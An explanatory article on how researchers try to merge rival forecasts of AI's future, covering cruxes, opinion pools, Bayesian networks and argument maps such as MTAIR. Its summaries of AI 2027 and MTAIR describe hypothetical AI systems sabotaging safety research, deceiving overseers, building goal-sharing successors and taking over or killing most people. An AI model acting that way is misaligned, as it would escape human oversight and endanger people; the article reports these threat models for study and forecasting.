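# Methods and limits of merging rival views of AI's future into a shared model

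## Rival accounts of where AI is going, and what merging them would mean

Researchers, forecasters and company leaders disagree about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will become, how soon, and how much it will change the world. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then surpass people at every intellectual task. Others expect AI to be a powerful technology of a familiar kind, with effects that build up over decades as firms, professions and laws adjust. Merging these views means finding a compact description of the disagreement that all sides can use. People have tried to do this by combining probabilities with formulas, mapping arguments, building sets of scenarios and simulation models, and bringing opponents together to talk.

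Published forecasts of AI progress differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, reviews forecasts as they stood in early 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, put AGI at about 2033, on criteria less demanding than many definitions. The latest large survey of AI researchers in the review, from 2023, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour.

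### Two accounts from 2025

Two publications from April 2025 came to represent the ends of this range. One, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is a dated scenario that presents a best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

The story centers on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve most at programming, which speeds up AI research, which produces better systems. By early 2026 in the story, AI software advances 1.5 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. In 2027 the systems come close to automating programming altogether, and the loop speeds up. Forecasters use "AI R&D automation" to mean using AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI, and "intelligence explosion" to mean the rapid, compounding growth in capability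 that might follow. In *AI 2027*, it takes about a year to get from automated programming to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

The rest of the scenario depends on politics. China steals the leading American company's model and so stays only months behind. Staff at the company notice signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and managers votes on whether to slow down. If they race on, the AI systems build successors that share their own goals, spread through government and industry, run a vast build-up of robots from 2028, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If they slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that even in the second ending people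 have too little time to be confident of success.

Lifland also said that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for the takeoff, though lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's own median had moved later by the time of publication. On the main points, the team wrote what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew were each improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the AI systems acquire. A reader can therefore reject many of the details and still accept the feedback loop, on which the argument depends.

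In the other publication, the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, "on the timescale of decades". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word "normal" isn't meant to play down AI's importance. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the view that it is something like a separate species.

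Their causal chain has four links: invention of a method; innovation, which turns the method into a product; adoption by users; and diffusion, in which organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates these in order with large language models, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps with it, and extreme personalisation. The early links depend on the later ones, because developers learn what to fix from how people use their products. The essay *Lab vs. Life* (2025) contrasts two cases. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, passed every human player after three hours of training. Self-driving cars have taken some twenty years, because each improvement has to be tested on real roads. *AI 2027* assumes that the most important progress can happen inside a laboratory, as AlphaZero's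 did, while Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving.

A few months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restated the thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many points at which to shape them. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in regulation or in the slowness of institutions, and a system cannot remove those limits by improving its own design. News about capabilities should therefore change readers' views very little. Narayanan and Kapoor told people who had warmed to the thesis out of disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, that they had probably misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day would not count against it either.

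The two works also differ in kind. *Lab vs. Life* notes that *AI 2027* is strictly a prediction, and that its authors do not endorse the choices their characters make. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription at once. This complicates merging the two, because a formula can average predicted dates but cannot handle a recommendation.

### Three questions that sort the positions

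A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. Sarma and colleagues use the word slightly more narrowly, to mean an empirical question on which different answers produce different timelines, and they identify three. Language models drafted most of their text under human direction, and the researchers then checked and revised it, catching some invented references. The three cruxes are an interpretation of published arguments, not the result of a poll or experiment.

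The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling, meaning training current kinds of models with more computing power and data. Those who think so point out that performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude. Doubters point to failures on unfamiliar problems and the limited supply of good human writing for training.

The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. One camp expects very capable systems to solve their own deployment problems. The other cites the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption.

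The takeoff crux is how quickly capabilities would keep rising after AI matched humans at key cognitive tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond. Sarma and colleagues describe three possibilities. Gains might come gradually over years, with each improvement put to use before the next arrives. They might come within months or weeks inside a laboratory. They might also be slowed by shortages of hardware, data or ideas, so that a decade or more separates automated research from superintelligence.

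From the answers Sarma and colleagues build a small set of typical positions:

| Position | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Present methods suffice, with small improvements | Fast | Compressed by AI-driven research | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling helps, but needs targeted new ideas | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
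| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Present methods hit fundamental limits | Not specified | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | May advance fast | Slow | May happen in laboratories without reaching the economy | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Sarma and colleagues treat *AI 2027* as the fullest public statement of scaling maximalism, and cite Narayanan and Kapoor for economic scepticism. That label fits Narayanan and Kapoor badly, because they say they are not AI sceptics and that their expectations for AI's effect on labour are at the more aggressive end among economists who study it.

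A deeper problem with the fit is that, of the three cruxes, only diffusion matters much to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, treated self-improving AI as a crux in his reply to their essay and was surprised to find so little about it there. They answered that it was not a crux for them, since they do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. In a footnote, though, they grant that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. By the definition above, that makes it something of a crux for them too, though a weaker one than it is for Alexander. A question can therefore divide two camps even when only one of them relies heavily on the answer.

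### What a shared model would contain

Three terms need definitions because people in the debate use them loosely. A *trajectory* is the path that AI capabilities and their effects take over time. A *scenario* is a description of one possible course of events; *AI 2027* is a scenario with a fork near the end. A *hypothesis* is a single claim about how AI will develop, which could be true or false independently of a whole scenario. For example, *AI 2027* includes the hypothesis that AI will automate programming before it automates the rest of AI research, which could be true even if no intelligence explosion ever follows.

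A *worldview* is larger than any of these. It is a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that support one another. The argument over how fast people are adopting AI shows how one works. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and those who expect rapid change take this as a sign that the old barriers to adoption have weakened. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a popular chart of the figure compares ChatGPT with services such as Facebook, which become useful only once other people have joined, and that trying a product is very different from reorganising work around it. They emphasise instead that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. They also observe that each side seems to grow surer of its own interpretation as more evidence comes in.

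A *shared model* is a small set of variables, causal links and outcomes that people with different views accept as a description of what they disagree about. They can accept it without committing to a forecast. RAND's three cruxes are a rough start on such a model. They allow two answers on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff, which makes twelve combinations. The table names only a few of these. People could dispute whether the unnamed ones are all coherent, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a middle ground exists between their view and *AI 2027*.

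### Four kinds of agreement

"Agreement" between rival views can mean at least four things, and people can have any one of them without the rest.

Agreement on terms means using each word for the same thing. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the first is predicting when a capability will exist and the second when it will affect the economy. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI embrace incompatible values and assumptions, which can make them hard to settle. Settling them would also leave much of the dispute in place. Sarma and colleagues find that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often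 reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They do not estimate how much of the disagreement definitions explain.

Two people agree on causal structure when they accept the same account of what affects what. For example, the researcher Tom Davidson has built a model of takeoff whose inputs include how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. They could accept every link in this model but enter different numbers, so that one gets a gradual transition and the other a sudden one. They could also disagree about whether to call the end point AGI.

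Agreement on probabilities can be the most deceptive of the four. Suppose two people each give a 10 per cent chance that AI will transform the economy by 2040. One expects present methods to stall, while the other expects very capable AI that hospitals, courts and factories take decades to adopt. Their estimates match today but would diverge as soon as such an AI appeared.

Agreement on priorities means wanting the same things done. An official who expects superintelligence within three years and a hospital regulator who thinks the idea is incoherent might both want independent tests of AI systems before wide use. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs, and have worked with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement. People can also share beliefs but differ on priorities. Sarma and colleagues remark that a government official and a venture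 capitalist who accept identical forecasts may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

These distinctions matter because people want a compact model for several purposes, and each purpose requires different kinds of agreement. To compare views, people need common terms and enough common causal structure to find the causal link they disagree about. For example, *AI 2027* contains many claims, and someone who only says it is implausible hasn't identified which of them is wrong.

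To find informative evidence, people need to share a causal structure but assign different probabilities within it. For example, on the capability crux, Sarma and colleagues note that both sides expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, so another high score should not change anyone's mind. Success or failure on problems unlike anything in the training data would distinguish between the two views, if researchers could design a good enough test.

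Choosing what to work on may need less agreement than either. A funder with money for one project has to know whether its value depends on a crux. If the project looks worthwhile however the crux is resolved, the funder can go ahead while the dispute continues. If it is worthwhile only in a world like that of *AI 2027*, the funder has to get a probability for that world from people who disagree.

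## What probability theory says about combining different views

Since at least the 1960s, statisticians and philosophers have studied how to combine people's conflicting probabilities into one. They call a formula for doing this an *opinion pool*. Different pools can give very different answers from the same forecasts, and each discards something the forecasters believe.

### Two kinds of average

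The *linear pool* is a weighted average. If n people give an event the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one, the pooled probability is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The *logarithmic pool* averages odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. For two people with equal weight, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of their odds:

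√(odds₁ × odds₂).

With unequal weights, the pool raises each person's odds to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results. For a question with more than two answers, the pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each answer, then rescales these means so they add up to one.

In a Forecasting Research Institute study, sceptical forecasters gave a median chance of 0.12 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and concerned forecasters gave 20 per cent. The linear pool of these two figures is about 10 per cent. The logarithmic pool uses their odds, which are 0.0012 and 0.25. The square root of the product of these odds is 0.017, which gives a probability of about 1.7 per cent.

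The answers differ so much because making the sceptics' small number even smaller barely changes the linear pool. If they had said 0.0012 per cent, a hundred times less, the linear pool would still be 10 per cent, while the logarithmic pool would fall to about 0.17 per cent. A single forecast of zero would make the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

One advantage of the linear pool is that the pooled probability of an event always stays within the range of the individual forecasts, so it matches them when they all agree. Another is that the pooled probability depends only on the probabilities people gave that event. As Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, this means nobody can change the answer to one question by adding others. With more than two possible states of the world, the linear pool is the only formula that has this second property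 and preserves unanimous opinions.

But people's answers to other questions can show how much to trust them. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors he doesn't know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The second answer could show that one professor deserves no weight at all, but a linear pool with fixed weights cannot use it. The weights also cannot vary by subject, although it would be natural to trust computer scientists more on capabilities and economists more on diffusion. Dietrich and List point out that with such weights, the pooled probabilities might not add up.

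The linear pool also gives different results depending on whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are averaged. Suppose both groups learn of evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If each group updates its own forecast, the sceptics move to 1.2 per cent and the concerned group to 71 per cent, which average to 36 per cent. If someone averages the original forecasts and then updates the average, the result is 53 per cent. The logarithmic pool gives 15 per cent in either order, a property that statisticians call *external Bayesianity*.

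No formula can have this property and also pool one event at a time, unless it ignores unanimous opinions or copies one person. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a reply from the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. That seems reasonable for a summary of a survey, but it is less reassuring for a funder who plans to act on the pooled number.

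The logarithmic pool has a different weakness, which is that its answer depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of two people who agree that the chance of no rain is 50 per cent, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain, and the other thinks the reverse. Pooling their views with heavy and light rain as separate outcomes raises the chance of no rain above 50 per cent, while treating all rain as one outcome leaves it at 50 per cent.

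Which pool to use depends on the purpose. Dietrich and List argue that the linear pool can represent a group fairly but does not make the best use of its evidence, and that the logarithmic pool suits people who interpret the same information differently. AI forecasters read many of the same papers, which favours the logarithmic pool's 1.7 per cent. But a reader who thinks the two groups' numbers are equally likely to be right should use their average, 10 per cent. Bates warns in *Dissolving AI Risk* that an average risk doesn't help anyone design a strategy, and that more effort should go into finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world.

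### Pushing the pooled forecast towards the extremes

Some forecasters move a pooled probability further from 50 per cent, which they call *extremising*. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the logarithmic pool's 1.7 per cent becomes 0.23 per cent and the linear pool's 10 per cent becomes 3.6 per cent.

The case for doing this rests on private information. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all give an event a 90 per cent chance, each on the basis of different evidence and each starting from a much lower figure. Someone who had seen all the evidence would be more than 90 per cent sure, so the pool should be too. When people share a starting probability (a *prior*) and have entirely separate evidence, the right method is to multiply. For two people, the pooled odds are

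odds₁ × odds₂ ÷ prior odds.

Extremising is also risky for questions about AI because this formula's answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody knows which prior the forecasters share, or whether they share one. From a prior of 50 per cent, forecasts of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent combine to 0.03 per cent, since both count as evidence against a catastrophe. From a prior of 1 per cent, they combine to about 3 per cent. From a prior of 0.01 per cent, they combine to 75 per cent, because even the sceptics' forecast is twelve times the prior.

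The other objection is that forecasters' evidence overlaps. If ten people believe in an intelligence explosion because they found the same essay convincing, multiplying their odds counts the essay ten times. For questions that resolve quickly, a forecaster can choose how far to extremise by checking what would have worked best in the past. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the case for extremising is weak here.

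In principle, a reader could treat each forecast as evidence and update on all of them. To do this, the reader would need a probability for every possible set of forecasts given each possible state of the world. Dietrich and List doubt that anyone could build such a model in practice, or that a group could agree on it.

### How averaging distorts structure

Pooling causes more trouble when people forecast several connected things. Let X be the hypothesis that AI research is automated, and Y that no outside bottleneck, such as a chip shortage or slow regulators, holds progress back. Suppose two people each treat X and Y as independent, so learning about one would not change their probability for the other. The first gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.9, and the second gives each 0.1.

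| Outcome | First person | Second person | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| X but not Y | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Y but not X | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The linear pool gives X and Y a probability of 0.5 each. If they were independent, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, but the pool gives 0.41. The pooled view therefore treats X and Y as strongly correlated, though neither person believes they are. If X happens, the pooled probability of Y rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

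The logarithmic pool keeps X and Y independent, but it raises the probability of X without Y to 25 per cent, when both people put it at 9 per cent. Almost the only thing the two people agree on is that X and Y will probably both hold or both fail, and the pool does not preserve that agreement.

Researchers disagree about how much the lost independence matters. Elkin and Pettigrew report an argument that a group whose pooled probabilities break a shared judgement of independence will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Dietrich and List argue that some judgements of independence are accidental, and that only those reflecting causal connections should be preserved. On this view, the two people's judgement should be preserved if they think X and Y have separate causes.

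A similar problem, known as the *discursive dilemma*, arises when people vote. Christian List and Philip Pettit studied it in 2002. Suppose one member of a panel accepts both X and Y, a second accepts only X, and a third accepts only Y. X and Y each have majority support, but two of the three members reject the claim that both are true. The panel will therefore accept "X and Y" if it votes on each claim separately, but reject it if it votes on the combined claim.

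Averaged probabilities do not contradict one another in this way, but the group must still choose between pooling the parts and multiplying them, which gives 0.25, and pooling the conclusion directly, which gives 0.41. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops the first approach, in which the group pools the probabilities of basic events and lets the results constrain the probabilities of events derived from them. This suits a shared model, whose purpose is to separate the parts. The group still has to agree on how the parts relate, because if X and Y each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

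### Pooling people who agree on the diagram

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which each event has a table of its probabilities given the events that point to it. Drawn with arrows from causes to effects, it is a natural form for a shared model. One might hope that people who agree on the arrows could pool their numbers and keep the diagram. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, prove that no opinion pool can guarantee this while meeting some mild conditions. With three or more yes/no events, no pool satisfies all of the following for every set of beliefs:

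- **Unanimity:** if everyone gives the same probability to every complete state of the world (a full list of which events happen), the pool does too.
- **No dictator:** the pool does not always copy one particular person.
- **Dependence on states:** the pooled probability of each complete state is proportional to a function of the probabilities people gave that state.
- **Independence of events:** if everyone treats two of the basic events as independent, the pool does too.

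The last two conditions force the pool to be a weighted sum of people's probabilities plus a constant, and unanimity makes the constant zero. That leaves only the linear pool, which breaks independence even with two events, as the table above shows. Without the unanimity condition, there is a useless solution that ignores everybody and gives every state the same probability.

The logarithmic pool always keeps two events independent when they are the only events in the model, but adding a third can make them dependent. Let Z be an intelligence explosion, and suppose both people agree that X and Y are independent causes of Z. If X and Y both hold, the first person gives Z a 90 per cent chance and the second gives it 10 per cent. They agree on the probability of Z in every other case. The pooled probabilities of X and Y are now 0.44 each, and the pooled probability that both hold is 0.17, when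 independence would require 0.20. The pooled probability of X has fallen from 0.50 to 0.44 although neither person has changed their mind about X.

Pennock and Wellman also prove that if people agree an event is independent of all the remaining events once a certain set of others is known, the logarithmic pool preserves that independence. For example, people might agree that whether users adopt an AI product depends on whether the product exists, and that the invention behind it has no further effect. The pool would keep this chain. It can fail to keep an agreed structure in which several causes lead to one outcome, a common pattern in arguments about AI risk. When people draw different diagrams of how the events are connected, the pooled model may need every connection that any of them drew, plus others, so it can be more complicated than any of the originals. A linear pool would generally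 need a connection between every pair of events.

Pennock and Wellman show that, even when people agree on the arrows, no opinion pool can always be computed by combining each table separately if it also satisfies unanimity and has no dictator. An opinion pool, by definition, depends only on people's probabilities for complete states, but the result of averaging tables depends on which way the arrows point. In their example, averaging the tables gives two events a 30 per cent chance of both happening. Reversing the arrow, without changing anyone's beliefs, gives 33 per cent.

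A group that has agreed on the direction of causation can still average the tables, on the grounds that its arrows are not arbitrary. This seems a sensible compromise. The group should then state that the result depends on its diagram as well as its members' opinions, and report each person's numbers alongside it.

### Averaging over models

*Bayesian model averaging* treats the rival views as candidate models of the world. Each model M gives a probability to an event E, and the analyst gives a probability to each model. The forecast is the sum

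P(E) = P(M₁) × P(E given M₁) + P(M₂) × P(E given M₂) + …

This has the same form as the linear pool, but each weight is now the probability that a particular model is right. When evidence arrives, the analyst multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that evidence, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

This reading explains the correlation in the table. Suppose an onlooker is certain that one of the two people is right and gives each an even chance. If X happens, the probability that the first person is right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because that person had given X a probability of 0.9 and the other had given it 0.1. The probability of Y then rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, because X is evidence about whom to trust on Y, even though it has no effect on Y itself.

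Elkin and Pettigrew use the same reasoning to defend the linear pool against the complaint that its result depends on whether the group pools or updates first. They describe two equally expert racegoers, one of whom thought it very likely that a certain horse had won the day before. When both learn that the horse did win, the one who expected it should get more weight. If the weights shift this way, the order of pooling and updating no longer matters.

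Model averaging requires the models to be *mutually exclusive*, so that at most one is right, and *jointly exhaustive*, so that at least one is. Published scenarios rarely meet either condition. Sarma and colleagues' economic sceptic can accept a rapid takeoff inside laboratories, which the first half of *AI 2027* also describes. The two views overlap, so giving each a weight and adding the results counts some futures twice. Suppose someone gives a 40 per cent chance to AI research being automated by 2030 and a 70 per cent chance to slow economic change. Scaling these to 36 and 64 per cent makes them add up to 100, but it wrongly treats them as mutually exclusive when both could happen.

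Leaving out possibilities can be worse. Suppose AI research is automated and an outside bottleneck then halts progress. Both people in the table gave this outcome 9 per cent, so their weights stay equal, and averaging their views still assumes that one of them is right. A sensible onlooker would suspect that both were wrong. Adding a "something else" model helps only if someone can say how likely each piece of evidence would be under it, which is hard to do for a model with no content.

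A better fix is to replace the scenarios with yes/no hypotheses. Two hypotheses, X and Y, define four outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. But each added hypothesis doubles the number of outcomes, so ten produce 1,024, and the outcomes lose much of what makes a scenario vivid. The method works for a small set of well-defined hypotheses but not for whole worldviews.

### Why sharing forecasts does not end the dispute

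In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior, update it by the rules of probability, and have *common knowledge* of each other's current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The theorem works because a forecast carries information about the evidence behind it, so forecasters can reach agreement without describing that evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50 per cent on whether present AI methods can reach AGI. Each privately runs a test that is twice as likely to succeed if the methods can reach AGI as if they can't. The first sees a success and announces 67 per cent, which tells the second how the test went. If the second also saw a success, the second announces 80 per cent and the first moves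 to match. If the second saw a failure, both end at 50 per cent.

Several of these conditions fail in the dispute over AI. The shared prior is the most doubtful. Sarma and colleagues observed that even people who work closely together and have the same data often disagree. This suggests that they started from different assumptions or interpret evidence differently, and the theorem doesn't imply that such people will agree. They may also mean different things by "AGI", in which case they are estimating the probabilities of different events.

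The theorem's common knowledge condition also fails. Each side can read the other's published number, but the theorem requires each to see that number as the product of sound reasoning from the same prior. A sceptic who thinks concerned forecasters have talked one another into their views will treat their estimate of 20 per cent as evidence more about those forecasters' social circle than about AI. The theorem also assumes that forecasters work out everything that follows from what they know, which real forecasters cannot do.

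Philosophers ask a weaker question: should learning that an equally able and well-informed person disagrees make you less confident? Elkin and Pettigrew discuss an example from David Christensen in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates a share of $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both friends should now consider the two answers equally likely. Others think the right response depends on the total evidence, since someone who hears a colleague deny that 2 + 2 = 4 should doubt the colleague. A forecaster in the AI dispute has more reason for self-doubt than that person, because the arguments are long and arithmetic can't settle them. But how much weight to give the other side depends on its reliability, which the two sides also disagree about.

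### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

A group could avoid these problems by reporting a range, such as 0.12 to 20 per cent, instead of a single number. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a version that keeps every weighted average of the group's opinions. For the two people in the table, that would include the 0.41 average and its unwanted correlation. Keeping only the two original sets of probabilities would exclude that average.

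In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a different way to show what people don't know. The paper's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. *Belief* measures the evidence for an outcome. At least one of the six sides has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* measures how much the evidence against the outcome leaves open. Up to four sides could have stars, so plausibility is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. A probability estimate based on the visible sides would be 1/3.

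Lohn suggests that experts split their view of a catastrophe into three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He shows that two groups could both be 0.05 per cent certain of catastrophe while giving probabilities of 0.1 and 25 per cent. The first group would be 49.95 per cent certain of no catastrophe and 50 per cent ignorant. The second would be 0.15 per cent certain of no catastrophe and 99.8 per cent ignorant. A single probability doesn't show that the groups agree on the case for catastrophe and differ only on the case against it and on how much anyone knows. Nobody has yet asked the forecasters whether this account describes their views.

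These numbers depend on how Lohn converts certainty into probability. He divides certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties, which leaves ignorance out. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give the second group a probability of about 50 per cent rather than 25.

Combining several experts' forecasts again requires choosing a formula. If neither group behind the earlier forecasts of 0.12 and 20 per cent admits any ignorance, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.02 per cent for agreement on catastrophe, 80 per cent for agreement on no catastrophe, and 20 per cent for a contradiction. *Dempster's rule* discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03 per cent. *Yager's rule* counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.02 per cent and a plausibility of 20 per cent. Both rules assume that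 the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful here. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends a version of the logarithmic pool.

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one expert is 99 per cent certain of a fast takeoff and another is 99 per cent certain of a gradual one, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to progress stalling. Stalling is the only outcome both allow, so under the rule it becomes certain. Lohn concedes that the variety of rules and their occasional paradoxes are an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts must still quantify the unknowable when they give belief and plausibility, and that analysts have more practice with probabilities.

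A defender of ordinary probability can object that the proposal is unnecessary. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes every estimate of doom as a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone should believe a claim given the evidence. On this view, the number already accounts for ignorance. Lohn could answer that readers can't tell from the number how much the forecaster knows, since 25 per cent might come from detailed knowledge or from almost none. But forecasters could supply that information without a new theory, by saying how far their probability would move if they learned the answer to a particular question.

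Officials can't decide what to do from belief and plausibility alone either. They also need a rule, such as preparing for the worst plausible case. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may prompt more aggressive policy. But plausibility is high for almost any danger that people know little about, so officials who acted on it alone would have trouble deciding which danger to deal with first.

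## Maps of the arguments

Before people can compare probabilities, they need to know which claims the probabilities are about and how those claims affect one another. An *argument map* shows this in a diagram. Each *node* stands for a hypothesis, and an arrow from one node to another means that whether the first is true affects how likely the second is. Mapmakers highlight the cruxes. An *influence diagram* works the same way but can also include decisions, such as which research to fund, and a computer can calculate with it once someone supplies the numbers.

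A map can be useful without any numbers. Two people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can follow the arrows back to the earliest node on which their answers differ. They can then argue about that node instead of catastrophe in general.

### Cottier and Shah's diagram

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment*, mapped disputes within AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their overseers intend. They wrote fifteen hypotheses as questions, and readers follow different arrows on the map depending on whether they answer "yes", "no" or "defer".

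One question is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Someone who answers yes has reason to fear that it would get round any ordinary safeguard, perhaps by deceiving its overseers. That favours research aiming at something close to proof that a system is safe. Someone who expects a collection of specialised AI services instead can hope that people will notice and correct failures as they arise. The likelihood of a sudden jump in capabilities also affects which approach to choose, since a jump would leave less time for corrections. "Defer" suits people who think nobody yet understands agency well enough to answer.

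The diagram loosely connects beliefs to research priorities. Cottier and Shah described the arrows as soft relations, not logical implications, and warned that readers might disagree with the reasoning written beside them. Months later, a reader asked about an arrow from agent-like AI to AI outcompeting people economically. The reply was that nobody had written down the reason in detail, so the original thinking was now uncertain. Readers can't easily dispute or correct an arrow without knowing the reason for it.

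### The MTAIR map

A larger team extended the diagram in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) and published its preliminary results in 2021. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke, Cottier, Englander and colleagues, 2022) sets out the resulting map, which draws on a literature review and discussions with experts. The map centres on *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the project's term for AI advanced enough that it would likely change the world drastically. Each main part of the map, or *module*, contains a smaller map.

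| Module | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What human evolution and other comparisons suggest about how hard it is to improve intelligence |
| Paths to HLMI | Which technologies could lead there, given progress in hardware, AI methods and neuroscience |
| Takeoff | Self-improvement, sudden jumps, and slower or more widely distributed progress |
| Mesa-optimisation | Whether training produces systems with goals of their own, much as evolution produced people who seek pleasure even at the expense of having children |
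| Safety agendas | Whether various kinds of research could make systems safer |
| Failure modes | Takeover by misaligned HLMI, or a gradual loss of human control |

The team drew the map in Analytica, commercial software for building decision models. The vendor's case study, *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, explains that blue nodes are hypotheses and disputed claims, green nodes are research agendas and red nodes are catastrophes. An arrow means that learning about one node would change the probability of another, even if neither causes the other. Networks of this kind do not allow arrows to form a loop, so the team represented self-improvement, the feedback loop at the centre of *AI 2027*, as a set of questions.

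One chain on the map links computer hardware to catastrophe. The falling cost of computation affects when developers reach HLMI. If HLMI acts as an agent, it is more likely to try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it could succeed is disputed separately. If it could, takeoff might be very fast, and one system or coalition might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Disaster is less likely if researchers have aligned the system in advance or can correct its mistakes as they appear.

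The map was the first of two stages. In the second, the team planned to collect probabilities from experts, let users replace these with their own, and calculate the chance of each catastrophe by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. A funder could then see how much the value of a research project would change if, for example, hardware improved faster than expected.

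### A small fragment with invented numbers

A simplified fragment of this chain shows what the second stage would have required. It has four yes/no questions. All the probabilities are invented.

| Question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Will HLMI act as an agent? | 60% |
| Will it try to improve itself? | 80% if it is an agent, 20% if not |
| Is rapid self-improvement feasible? | 50% |
| Will takeoff be very fast? | 70% if HLMI tries and it is feasible; 10% if HLMI tries but it is not feasible; 20% if it is feasible but HLMI does not try; 5% if neither |

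The chance that HLMI tries to improve itself is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 per cent. The chance of a very fast takeoff is the sum of four cases:

0.56 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.28.

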